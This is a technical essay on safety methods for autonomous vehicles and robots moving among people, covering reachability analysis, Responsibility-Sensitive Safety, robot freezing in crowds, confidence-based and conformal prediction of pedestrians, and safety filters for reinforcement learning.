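The standard method divides the range of each variable into points and stores a value of $V$ for every combination. Leung and colleagues used 13 points for each of the two position variables and 9 for each of the other five, or just under 10 million combinations. The calculation took about 70 hours on an eight-core desktop processor. A five-variable problem, with the same car and a wall, took 40 minutes.

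Even the 70-hour grid was coarse. Its 13 points covered 30 meters of road, so neighboring points were 2.5 meters apart, about half the length of a car, and the software had to interpolate between them. Doubling the number of points along every axis would multiply the combinations by $2^7 = 128$. A finer grid also requires shorter time steps, so the computation would take roughly 256 times as long, or two years instead of 70 hours.

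*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates the size of a finer grid, with 101 points per axis. Two variables need 10,201 values, and six need more than a trillion, which take up several terabytes. A seventh variable multiplies this by 101. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables on standard hardware, unless the problem has a special structure that lets engineers split it up.

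Each extra pedestrian adds at least two variables for position, and two more if velocity matters. A joint table for a car and three pedestrians at one corner is therefore already infeasible to compute. Leung and colleagues had this problem with only one other car and a wall, so they computed a separate table for each because a joint table would have required too much computation. But a maneuver that avoids the other car may lead into the wall, and separate tables cannot guarantee that some action avoids both.

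Neural networks can approximate $V$ without a grid. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate values on benchmark problems with up to 80 variables. Oh and colleagues trained a network for a simulated four-legged robot with 36 variables, and trained an adversary to disturb the robot. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the filter they propose, in 38 percent with a simpler filter that switches to an evasive action at the last moment, and in 16 percent with no filter. If $V$ were exact, the simpler filter would also keep a robot safe whenever it started in a safe state, so its failures probably reflect errors in the learned values. The adversary was also a learned approximation, and may have missed worse disturbances. Results like these are good evidence that a robot is hard to knock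 over, but unlike the theorem, they do not guarantee safety.

### Limits that a reasonable driver would assume

A faster computer would not settle what belongs in $\mathcal{D}$. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car in the middle of a highway, surrounded by other cars. If those cars all close in, it cannot avoid a crash. A car that had to avoid this position entirely could never leave the parking lot. Human drivers accept the risk because they assume that others will behave reasonably, and the law requires them to take reasonable care, not to guard against everything.

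The three researchers, at the driving-technology company Mobileye, turned this idea into a set of mathematical rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Under RSS, drivers must not run into the car ahead, cut in recklessly, or force their way through just because they have priority. They must take care where they can't see well and avoid any crash they can avoid without causing another.

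The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose the ego car is behind another car in the same lane:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{ego}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear (ego) car and the front car. The ego car has a reaction time $\rho$, during which it may accelerate at up to $a$. The first two terms give the distance it covers in that time. It then brakes at $b_{\text{ego}}$ or harder, and the third term is the distance it needs to stop from its higher speed. The last term is the front car's stopping distance if it brakes at $b_{\text{front}}$, the hardest braking assumed under the rules.

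Take both cars at 20 meters per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and ego braking of 4 m/s². The ego car covers 10 meters plus 0.4 meters while reacting, reaches 21.5 meters per second, and needs another 57.8 meters to stop, which makes 68.2 meters in all. The gap then depends on what the front car may do:

| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Its stopping distance | Minimum gap |
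|---|---|---|
| Stops instantly | 0 m | 68.2 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 43.2 m |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 18.2 m |

The control bound alone changes the answer by a factor of almost four. The gap also depends on the ego car's own abilities. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) lists example values of 0.3 seconds for reaction time and 2 m/s² for acceleration. With the two braking rates at 4 and 8 m/s², these values reduce the gap at this speed from 43 to 34 meters.

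The last row of the table is a limiting case. The proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the ego car commits to braking, which makes the gap smallest either at the start or once the ego car has stopped. If the front car could brake at no more than 3 m/s², the formula would give a gap of 1.5 meters. But the ego car would gain 5.25 meters on it in the first 3.5 seconds and hit it while both were still moving. Anyone who reuses the formula for a heavy truck ahead should check this condition first.

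The guarantee follows by induction. While the gap exceeds $d_{\min}$, the ego car may drive in any way. When the gap becomes too small, the car has $\rho$ seconds to react and must then brake at $b_{\text{ego}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula accounts for this response, so no collision can happen before the gap is safe again, and the same argument then applies again. Hasuo describes the benefit as replacing a question about the future with a condition on present speeds and positions, which the car can check immediately.

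RSS also scales to crowded roads much better than a grid does. The ego car works out its response to each nearby car separately, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of cars. Each response sets an upper limit on the ego car's acceleration, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this depends on how the rules divide the duties between drivers. If a driver also had to speed up when a car approached fast from behind, that duty could contradict the duty to brake for a car in front, and the ego car would have to consider all the cars together.

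### Not causing a crash and not being in one

RSS guarantees that the ego car will never cause a crash, as its rules define causing one. Another driver can still run into it from behind, and the surrounded car on the highway is still helpless. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no crashes if every road user kept to the assumptions and responded as the rules require. Hasuo compares this to a contract, in which each driver may rely on the others to follow the rules and in return must follow them too.

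The promise also fails if the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit. Suppose the ego car follows at 43.2 meters, assuming that the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² at most, but that car brakes at 10 m/s². The front car then stops in 5 fewer meters than the formula assumes. An ego car that did no more than the distance rule requires would hit it at about 6 meters per second, or 23 kilometers an hour. The ego car could avoid the crash by braking harder than 4 m/s², and the fifth rule obliges it to do so if it can without causing another crash, but the following distance no longer guarantees that it will stop in time.

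Defining blame helps manufacturers with liability as well as safety. Hasuo notes that unclear liability is a serious burden for companies that want to sell automated cars, and that RSS addresses this by making the party that broke the rules liable. This does less for a pedestrian hit by a car that was not at fault. The rules may also fail to capture fault properly. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into a formal logic of obligations, which separates what a car will do from what it ought to do. They derived that a car can obey the rules they formalized and still facilitate an accident, and concluded that the rules need more work.

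### Who chooses the numbers

If the ego car assumes no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, it has to treat every car ahead as though it were standing still, which makes normal traffic impossible. A low limit keeps traffic moving, but cars ahead will exceed it more often. The ego car can't measure the right limit because it doesn't know what brakes the car ahead has. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

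Standards and regulations have so far defined these limits more in words than in numbers. Hasuo singles out IEEE 2846 among the efforts to bring RSS into engineering standards. Published in 2022, it lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model should make about the reasonably foreseeable behavior of other road users, such as how hard a car ahead may brake, but leaves the values to whoever applies it. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that a system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Its guidance uses a model of a competent and careful human driver to determine which sudden cut-ins a system should handle.

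"Foreseeable" limits what others may do, while "preventable" concerns the ego car. Whether a collision was preventable depends on the moment from which we judge it. Once a pedestrian has stepped out just ahead of the car, it may be too late to brake, though a lower speed on the approach would have prevented the collision. With the Isaacs equation, choosing that moment doesn't require a legal judgment. If stepping out is in $\mathcal{D}$, a car that approached the curb too fast to stop was already in an unsafe state before the pedestrian moved.

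Designers can also choose the limits themselves. Christie and Losey model the interaction between a person and a drone as a zero-sum game and let the designer set the range of human actions that the drone guards against. A narrower range makes the drone rely more on its prediction of what the person will do. People in their user study reported feeling safer with this drone than with the alternatives. That result favors the method, but it is weak evidence of how often people would exceed a given range. A fixed range also ignores whatever the robot learns about the individual.

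### How caution blocks every path

Limits on what others might do can sound modest and still leave a robot almost no room to move. A pedestrian who can walk at 2 meters per second in any direction could be anywhere within 6 meters after three seconds, a circle 12 meters across and wider than a typical two-lane street. If people are scattered at random over a plaza with one person for every 25 square meters, which is far from crowded, a robot that plans to stay out of everyone's circle can use only about 1 percent of the plaza.

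Working backward from collisions helps because the robot can count on being able to stop later, but only if stopping is safe. If any contact counts as harm and people can move faster than the robot, a determined pedestrian can always catch it, and $V$ is negative all around her. The designer therefore has to exclude contact with a stationary or nearly stationary robot from the failure set. Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, count a collision only if a person is within 0.8 meters while the robot is moving faster than 0.3 meters per second. They let the robot creep instead of stopping because people easily avoid slow objects. With a failure set like this, slowing down in time always keeps the robot safe, so a cautious robot slows down very often.

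In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem. When the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. Trautman and Krause argued that uncertainty in the forecasts has little to do with the problem, even though better forecasts would shrink the area the robot must avoid.

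For example, suppose three people, each half a meter wide, walk side by side toward a robot in a corridor 4 meters wide. They leave 2.5 meters of free space, split into four gaps of about 0.6 meters, and the robot needs 0.8 meters. Even with a perfect forecast of the path each person would take if the robot stayed still, it finds no gap wide enough, so it stays still. The people walk past or around it as forecast, and nothing that happens reveals a mistake. But if the robot had moved forward, one of them would have shifted 20 centimeters to the side and opened a gap. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) conclude from this line of work that even exact knowledge of everyone's path does not prevent freezing without a model of how people and robot avoid each other jointly.

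*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013) supports the claim with experiments. At densities near one person per square meter, a planner that modeled mutual avoidance did about as well as a human operator steering the robot remotely. A planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third planner, which only reacted to what was nearby, failed above 0.55 people per square meter. Freezing can be a safety problem as well as a waste of time. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) note in *Frozone* that a frozen robot may swing back and forth in the middle of a crowd, which can cause a collision.

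### Keeping the robot moving

A robot that uses a model of mutual avoidance gets through the corridor by assuming that people will make room, but some of them won't. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) criticizes earlier joint models for assuming cooperation. In its own model, avoidance emerges as each person pursues their own aims and takes the others' actions into account. This is a better assumption, but the robot still has to be right about people's aims.

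Lo and colleagues drove a robot through a public atrium to see how people respond to it. Some adjusted their path as they would for another person, some gave it a very wide berth, and others walked closely in front of it without yielding. People who have learned that a robot always stops may have even less reason to yield. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports that two planners trained by reinforcement learning had more collisions in simulations where pedestrians replayed recorded paths and did not react to the robot. A robot that relies on others to make room may therefore freeze less often but collide with people more often.

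Lo and colleagues propose a planner that uses an ordinary prediction of cooperative pedestrians for most of an encounter and assumes the worst only at critical states, where an action could do irreversible damage. When people cross paths, the critical state comes just before they pass each other. The planner discards any action that would let a pedestrian cause a collision by changing speed within a set limit. This limit is a control bound, but it applies for a second or so instead of the whole encounter.

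They tested it in simulation with a robot and three pedestrians whose paths crossed, drawing the pedestrians at random from the types they had seen in the atrium. Over 20 trials, the robot lost an average of 3.22 seconds compared with heading straight for its goal. A planner that assumed the worst throughout lost 4.95 seconds. Neither collided with anyone, while a planner with no worst-case check collided in 70 percent of trials.

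A third planner predicted cooperative behavior throughout and checked for the worst case only one step ahead, as it moved. It lost 3.35 seconds, about the same as the planner that looked for critical states in advance, and also had no collisions. Both planners saved most of their time by not constantly assuming the worst case. The advantage of looking for critical states in advance was a smoother ride, with 55 percent fewer unplanned slowdowns. Twenty trials without a collision are also compatible with a true collision rate as high as 14 percent, and Lo and colleagues exclude hostile pedestrians, who might remain a threat after the moment of passing.

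A robot can also avoid places where it is likely to freeze. The planner of Sathyamoorthy and colleagues identifies pedestrians approaching the robot, predicts their positions a short time ahead, draws a boundary around those positions and steers past it with the smallest possible change of direction. The planner doesn't assume that anyone will cooperate, and it reduced freezing by more than 80 percent compared with earlier methods. They intend it for crowds of up to one person per square meter, and concede that beyond a certain density it is hard to avoid freezing completely without people's help. The planner in *HiCrowd* joins a stream of people heading the same way. It froze less often than the methods it was compared with, whether or not the simulated pedestrians reacted to the robot.

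Much of this evidence is weak on crowd density. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities or tests in crowds denser than those the designers had worked with. A robot that moves freely on a train platform with one person per two square meters may still freeze or hit people when a train arrives and the platform fills.

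## Predicting others and measuring how far to trust the prediction

A robot that guards against everything people could do often has no safe path left. It has more room to move if it predicts where people will probably go and avoids only those places. But people depart from predictions, so the robot needs a margin around each one, and it has to detect a failing prediction early enough to act.

### Confidence in a model of a person

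Many forecasting methods treat a person as someone who has a goal and usually takes the cheapest way to reach it. For a pedestrian heading to a bus stop, walking straight there costs little and turning back costs more. The noisy-rational model gives each action $u$ a probability that falls as its cost $c(u)$ rises:

$$P(u) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{-\beta c(u')}}$$

When $\beta$ is large, she almost always picks the action the model rates best. When it is zero, she picks at random. Researchers usually treat $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposes treating it as a measure of how well the robot's model fits her. For example, a pedestrian who turns back may be acting rationally because she left her umbrella in a café, but the model predicts her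 poorly because it doesn't include the umbrella.

Suppose she can walk on toward the bus stop at a cost of 1 or veer toward the road at a cost of 3. The car considers two values of $\beta$ and initially treats them as equally likely.

| | Walks on (cost 1) | Veers toward the road (cost 3) |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.55 | 0.45 |

She veers toward the road twice. Each move multiplies the odds in favor of $\beta = 1$ by 0.12/0.45, or about 0.26, so the car's belief in the confident model falls from 0.50 to 0.21 and then to 0.07. The forecast is an average of the two models weighted by belief, so the probability that her next move is toward the road rises from 28 to 43 percent. Confidence returns more slowly, because an ordinary move multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and undoing the two surprises takes six ordinary moves.

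The car can tell from a low $\beta$ that none of its models fits, which it cannot tell from a belief over types alone. Fisac and colleagues also shift the belief back toward uniform between observations, because a model may fit a person well for one part of her walk and badly for the next.

The robot runs the model forward to compute the probability that the person will be at each place at each future moment. For each moment, it draws a box around its planned position, enlarged by the largest error its controller can make in following the plan, and adds up the probability that the person will be inside. If the sum exceeds 1 percent at any moment, the planner discards the plan. When the robot's belief shifts to a low $\beta$, the probability spreads over more ground, more plans fail the test, and the robot gives the person more space.

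The 1 percent limit applies to each moment, but designers usually want to limit the risk of the whole plan. Fisac and colleagues approximate the whole plan's risk by the risk at its riskiest moment, which they acknowledge is optimistic. A plan with five moments at 0.9 percent would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 4.5 percent. Fisac and colleagues expect constant replanning to make up for some of the difference.

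They flew a small quadcopter near a walking person, but compared methods in simulation. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people, replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, and either inferred $\beta$ or fixed it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model, the version that inferred $\beta$ almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer to the person. Inferring $\beta$ also got the robot to its goal sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, all three versions kept similar distances, but inferring $\beta$ saved several seconds.

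People in a recording cannot react to the robot, and the model assumes that real people don't either. This is reasonable for a small drone in a large room but not for a car creeping into a crosswalk.

A low $\beta$ is also less cautious than it sounds. It describes someone who picks a random direction at each step. Ten random half-meter steps typically take that person about 1.6 meters from the start, while ten in a straight line cover 5 meters. A robot that has lost confidence in its model may therefore still underestimate how far someone will get by walking briskly toward a place the robot doesn't know about.

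The car also takes time to lose confidence in its prediction. If it observes the pedestrian every half second, two surprising moves take one second. At 5 meters per second, the car travels 5 meters in that time, then another 2.5 meters while braking.

A neural network that predicts collisions directly has no $\beta$, but designers can train several and compare their predictions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How trained networks on overlapping samples of the same experience. The predictions tended to agree in familiar situations and disagree in new ones, and the planner penalized disagreement. In simulation, disagreement rose when the researchers added sensor noise or hid the pedestrian's position. The robot also had fewer collisions than one that ignored disagreement.

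Lütjens and colleagues raised the penalty gradually during training, because a high penalty from the start would have discouraged the learner from trying anything unfamiliar. This works in a simulator, where early collisions hurt nobody. On a street, this order would be wrong because the learner would take the most risks when it knew the least about its surroundings.

### A margin from past errors

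Conformal prediction makes no attempt to explain why people move as they do. It takes any predictor, looks at how wrong it has been, and uses those errors to set the margin. The error score can simply be the distance between the place where the predictor put a pedestrian and the place where she turned out to be. Given $N$ past scores, the car sorts them and takes the

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest}$$

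as the radius of a circle around the new forecast, where the brackets mean rounding up. The pedestrian will then end up outside the circle with probability at most $\alpha$.

Suppose the car has nine past errors, in meters: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.6. For $\alpha = 0.2$, it needs the eighth smallest, so the radius is 0.9 meters, and the planner adds this to its usual clearance. For $\alpha = 0.1$, it needs the ninth smallest, and the radius rises to 1.6 meters. For $\alpha = 0.05$, it would need the tenth smallest, but there are only nine errors, so the radius is infinite.

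The guarantee assumes that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change how probable they are. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being one of the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 0.9 meters. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is very inaccurate, but the circle will then be large.

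Although errors drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable, those from successive half seconds of one encounter usually aren't, because one large error tends to follow another. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) score each encounter as a whole by its largest error over all moments, forecast lengths and people, after scaling each error so that long-range forecasts don't dominate. The resulting margins cover everyone throughout the encounter with the chosen probability.

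A very small $\alpha$ requires a lot of data. To guarantee by this method alone that people will leave the region in at most 1 of 100,000 turns, the car needs records of 99,999 earlier turns. At a thousand turns a day, collecting them takes 100 days, and by then the season and the traffic may have changed. The actual collision rate should be lower than $\alpha$, since a collision also requires the car to be where the person goes. In simulations by Rahaman and colleagues, collisions happened only when the other agents ended up well outside their predicted regions.

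The probability is also an average over all kinds of encounters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 encounters involve someone running. A circle large enough for 900 of the 950 other encounters, but for none of the runners, still satisfies a 90 percent guarantee.

### When the street changes by itself

A new bus route or a football match changes how people cross a street, even if the car drives exactly as before. The old and new prediction errors are then no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer holds.

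One answer is to widen the margin enough to cover a stated amount of change. If the change can add at most 0.3 meters to any error, the radius grows from 0.9 meters to 1.2. If up to 10 percent of encounters may be of a kind not in the records, the car needs the 90 percent radius, 1.6 meters, to keep an 80 percent guarantee. Rahaman and colleagues' framework allows for both kinds of change, but they concede that nobody can know the size of a change without prior knowledge or data. Someone has to choose or estimate it, as with the control bound in a worst-case analysis.

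Allowing for a large change requires a large margin. A generative model trained to produce synthetic errors for current conditions can keep the margin small. It identifies those conditions from something the robot can observe, such as traffic density. The extra margin then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic and real errors.

The tests used a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, whose speeds were changed slightly and whose destinations were moved sideways. With the old margins, the robot often violated its safety limits if it planned its whole path at the start. Replanning prevented many of these collisions, although the margins still covered the obstacles less often than intended. With the wider margins, the robot met its 90 percent target in all ten versions of the corridor, five of which had supplied training data for the generative model.

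These changes were mild, with the range of speeds shifting from 0.5–1.0 to 0.55–1.05. Rahaman and colleagues also mention changes in social norms as a motivation, but the experiment included no such changes, and no sensor measures whether people in a neighborhood have started to cross on red. They leave changes that the robot itself causes to future work.

### Adjusting the margin on the road

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the margin after every forecast. A simple version adjusts the radius $q_t$ directly. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the person ended up outside the circle and 0 otherwise:

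$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size $\eta$ of 0.5 meters, the radius grows by 45 centimeters after a miss and shrinks by 5 after a hit. Adding up all the changes over $T$ forecasts gives the miss rate:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \alpha + \frac{q_{T+1} - q_1}{\eta T}$$

If no error exceeds 5 meters, the radius cannot exceed 5.45 meters. If the radius starts at 0.9 meters, the forecast error therefore exceeds it at most 10.9 percent of the time over 1,000 forecasts. This bound assumes almost nothing about people, and it holds even if the street changes every day or someone is trying to defeat the car's predictions.

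However, the adaptive guarantee ensures very little about any particular moment. Suppose the car makes 900 forecasts about people far away and 100 about people right in front of it. It can miss every one of the 100 and still meet its 10 percent target. A rule that ignored the data could also meet the target by treating the whole street as off limits nine times in ten and none of it the tenth time. An ordinary conformal guarantee limits the chance that the next encounter goes wrong, as long as exchangeability holds. Rahaman and colleagues reject the adaptive guarantee for planning because it limits only the average over a long run.

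The margin also shrinks during quiet periods. After eighteen accurate forecasts of people standing at a bus stop, a margin of 0.9 meters has fallen to zero, even though one of them may be about to run for the bus.

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, are unusually explicit about what an adaptive guarantee leaves out. Their robot plans a path through a crowd, checks it against the current margins, and tries a set of cautious maneuvers if the path fails. They bound the fraction of time steps in which the robot gets too close to someone by the sum of four terms:

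- the target miss rate
- a slack term that shrinks as the run gets longer
- the fraction of steps in which the robot's sensors lost track of a pedestrian
- the fraction of steps in which no available action passed the check

The last term can be large. The proof relies on the radius becoming infinite when misses accumulate, and no action can pass a check against an infinite circle. In a difficult crowd, the robot may keep its miss rate down only by sometimes having no certified action. The slack term also shrinks slowly, in proportion to $1/\log T$. If the designer sets its constant to 0.1, it still adds about one percentage point after a million steps.

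In simulations by Guo and colleagues, the standard adaptive method repeatedly produced infinite margins when conditions shifted, and the robot reached its goal in only 20 percent of trials. With either of two methods that kept margins steadier, the robot always reached its goal but collided in 20 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for the standard method. Each setting had ten trials, so the difference in collisions is a single trial.

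### Where learned predictors go wrong

A margin based on average errors is least reliable in rare situations, where current predictors also do worst. Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, searched nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, for pairs of vehicles about to cross paths at nearly the same time. They found only 351 among 16,756 pairs (2.1 percent), so a predictor could misjudge all of them and still have a low average error.

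They then tested predictors on 41 such pairs, asking which vehicle would go first. AgentFormer, a neural network, produces five alternative forecasts for the whole scene. In about 70 percent of time steps, all five left out an order that was still physically possible. Its most likely forecast had the right order 74.0 percent of the time. Assuming that both vehicles would keep their speed and direction did better, at 80.6 percent. In four of the 41 pairs, the network was still wrong just before the order became inevitable. The car can't handle a mistake like this by adding half a meter to its margin, because a circle large enough to include both outcomes might cover most of the intersection.

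Larger tests also show that predictors do worse in risky situations. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) took about 45,000 scenarios from Waymo's public data, trained five predictors on the less dangerous ones, and kept the most safety-relevant 15 percent for the test. The error in the final predicted position rose by 11 percent on average, and predicted paths ran into another road user's actual path 26 percent more often. When they split the data at random, the average change was under 1 percent.

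Position accuracy was a poor guide to safety. In the risky scenarios, Wayformer had the smallest final position errors, but 6.6 percent of its forecasts involved a collision, compared with 5.3 percent for a naive predictor that used neither the map nor information about other road users. Better training may help somewhat. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) tested a predictor on unfamiliar combinations of familiar driving situations and found that error rose by 5.0 percent in an easier setting and 14.7 percent in a harder one. Their training method reduced these increases to 2.8 and 11.5 percent.

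An ambulance running a red light is an outside change that makes everyone nearby drive differently. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven learned predictors on simulated encounters. The best was off by an average of 1.88 meters over the next five seconds, compared with 1.44 meters for simply assuming constant speed and direction. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned predictors, because none had trained in the simulator and some had learned only from highway traffic. Zhu and colleagues also used only one episode for each type of encounter.

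Case studies suggest why these failures are hard to fix. *MoCAR* (2026) attributes most of its errors to drivers who turned later than expected or did something less common while the model predicted the path that best fit the map. In *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model predicted that a car on a two-way road would go forward, but it unexpectedly reversed. *SAIL* (2026) traces its most extreme failures to missing or barely visible information, such as a hidden obstacle that makes a driver brake, and more data will not reveal an obstacle that the sensors cannot detect.

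Sometimes information about other actors is available but takes effect too late. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined the internal activity of a model trained to imitate drivers. The model's signal about surrounding vehicles stayed weak and diffuse until the last ten steps before a collision.

### Forecasts compared with the worst case

Each method relies on a different assumption, and each fails in its own way:

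| Method | What it assumes about others | What happens if this is false |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | They stay within the control bound | The guarantee ends for that encounter |
| Confidence $\beta$ | They fit the model, or depart from it early enough to notice | The robot may hit someone before its confidence falls |
| Conformal prediction | New encounters resemble the recorded ones | Misses become more common than promised |
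| Adaptive conformal prediction | Their errors have some upper limit | The margin may never catch up with the errors |

A broken control bound is easy to recognize. If the analysis assumes that pedestrians move at 3 meters per second at most, one who runs at 4 shows the assumption is wrong. But a failing conformal margin is hard to distinguish from bad luck for a long time. Suppose engineers expect a miss rate of 10 percent and raise an alarm if they see ten or more misses in 50 encounters. If the true rate is still 10 percent, this rule gives a false alarm only about 2 percent of the time, but if the rate has doubled to 20 percent, the rule detects the change only 56 percent of the time.

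Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, tried to make the worst-case approach less cautious by combining it with a forecast. Their car still treats the encounter as a game against the other driver, but it limits that driver's possible controls to those a model predicts are likely. In the model, the driver either leads and expects the car to adapt, or follows and makes room. The car keeps a joint belief over the driver's role and $\beta$, drops every future path with a probability of 0.001 or less, and guards against the most extreme braking, acceleration and steering in the remaining paths.

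When $\beta$ is low, all paths become about equally likely, so the bound excludes few of them and widens to cover nearly everything the other car can physically do. Low confidence therefore leads to worst-case caution here, unlike in the quadcopter's forecasts.

They simulated a car merging into a roundabout, with 20 interactions per test:

| Safety check | Other driver | Override rate | Collisions |
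|---|---|---|---|
| Full worst case | Fits the model | 23.3 | 0% |
| Model with $\beta$ | Fits the model | 4.7 | 0% |
| Full worst case | Ignores the car | 42.1 | 0% |
| Model with $\beta$ | Ignores the car | 41.7 | 0% |
| Model without $\beta$ | Ignores the car | 11.3 | 25% |

The override rate measures how often the safety controller took over from the planner. It fell by four-fifths when the other driver fit the model. When the driver held the same controls throughout, as a distracted driver might, the car went back to almost full worst-case caution. When Tian and colleagues removed $\beta$ and let the car trust its model completely, it hit this driver in a quarter of the interactions. They also tested a version that kept $\beta$ but assumed that other drivers ignore the car. A driver who made room then fit the model poorly, and the override rate was 24.7, no better than with the full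 worst case.

This is good evidence for combining the two approaches, but the distracted driver was an easy case because he never fit the model. A driver who cooperates at first and then stops would be harder. In the example with two values of $\beta$, ten ordinary moves raise the odds favoring the confident model to about 110 to 1. If the belief doesn't drift back between observations, it then takes four surprising moves, or two seconds, before the car favors the other model.

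## Restricting what the learner may try

A control bound or a margin around a forecast protects people only if something enforces it. In a learning car, a safety filter does this, so even an untrained learner can practice the turn.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose the car at the corner can either wait or pull out at one of three accelerations. Several times a second, it goes through the same steps:

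1. The learner proposes an action, such as pulling out briskly. Early in training, the choice may be random.
2. The filter works out where the action would take the car and where the others could be by then, given what it assumes about them. It also checks that the car would still have a safe way to continue.
3. If the action passes, the car carries it out.
4. If the action fails, the car follows its fallback policy, for instance by staying behind the line.
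5. The learner observes the new state and the reward, and updates its policy.

The check must extend well past the next moment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on such filters, gives the example that a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before the edge. Its filter, called a shield, comes from the same kind of worst-case game as the Isaacs equation, but with a finite list of situations. In one test, a robot shared a small grid with an opponent that circled the center, and computing the shield took 0.6 seconds. That shield relied on a precise model of how the opponent moved, and nobody has such a model for a pedestrian.

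### Masking, switching and correcting

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts filters into three groups by what they do about an unsafe action.

Masking removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses. For example, a learner might wait with probability 0.1 and pull out gently, normally or briskly with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If only waiting and pulling out gently are safe, masking rescales their probabilities to 1/3 and 2/3. This is easy with a short list of actions, but Krasowski and colleagues knew of no efficient general method for continuous controls such as steering angle.

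Switching lets the learner choose anything and replaces an unsafe choice with another action, usually from the fallback policy. Minimal correction, which they call projection, instead picks the permitted action closest to the learner's proposal. One common version uses the value $V$ from reachability analysis, the smallest margin the car can guarantee from now on:

$$\text{minimize } \|u - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(x_{\text{next}}) \ge (1-c)\,V(x)$$

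With $c = 0.1$ and a current margin of 4 meters, the margin can fall no lower than 3.6 meters in the next step and 3.24 meters in the one after. The car therefore slows gradually as it gets closer to danger. A filter that switches only when $V$ reaches zero lets the car approach at full speed and then brakes hard.

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) compared a gradual filter with last-moment switching in a racing simulator, with 83 human drivers in place of a learner. The gradual filter was at least as robust, and drivers found it more comfortable and felt more in control. At a real corner, it should also help the driver behind, who has less time to react to a sudden stop. However, a gradual filter generally keeps the car within a smaller safe set than switching does.

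The evidence favors switching for training a learner, though it comes from simple tasks. Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods with five learning algorithms on balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone, neither of which involved another actor. All three methods prevented every violation, and switching gave the highest reward on average. Correction also had small numerical errors that left the computer unable to find a permitted action.

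### What goes into the log

An override creates a problem for step 5, because the action the learner proposed is not the one that produced the result. Suppose the learner proposes pulling out, the filter makes the car wait, and the car loses a tenth of a point for the delay. If the log pairs the proposal with this result, the learner concludes that pulling out only loses a tenth of a point, when it could have caused a crash. The entry is accurate while the same filter stays in place, since proposing to pull out does lead to waiting, but it becomes dangerously wrong once engineers loosen the filter.

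Logging the executed action avoids this error but can cause another. Some algorithms assume that actions appear in the log as often as the current policy would choose them. If the policy proposes pulling out 90 percent of the time and the filter blocks every attempt, the log contains only waiting. The algorithm then gives waiting ten times the weight it should have. In the drone experiments, logging the executed action made learning worse with switching but helped with correction, which changes the proposal less.

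The best results came from recording the action the learner proposed and subtracting a penalty from its reward when the shield overrode that action. But a penalty also changes the learner's objective. In the grid with the circling opponent, the only learner that found the best route received no penalty. It submitted three actions in order of preference, and the shield chose the first safe one.

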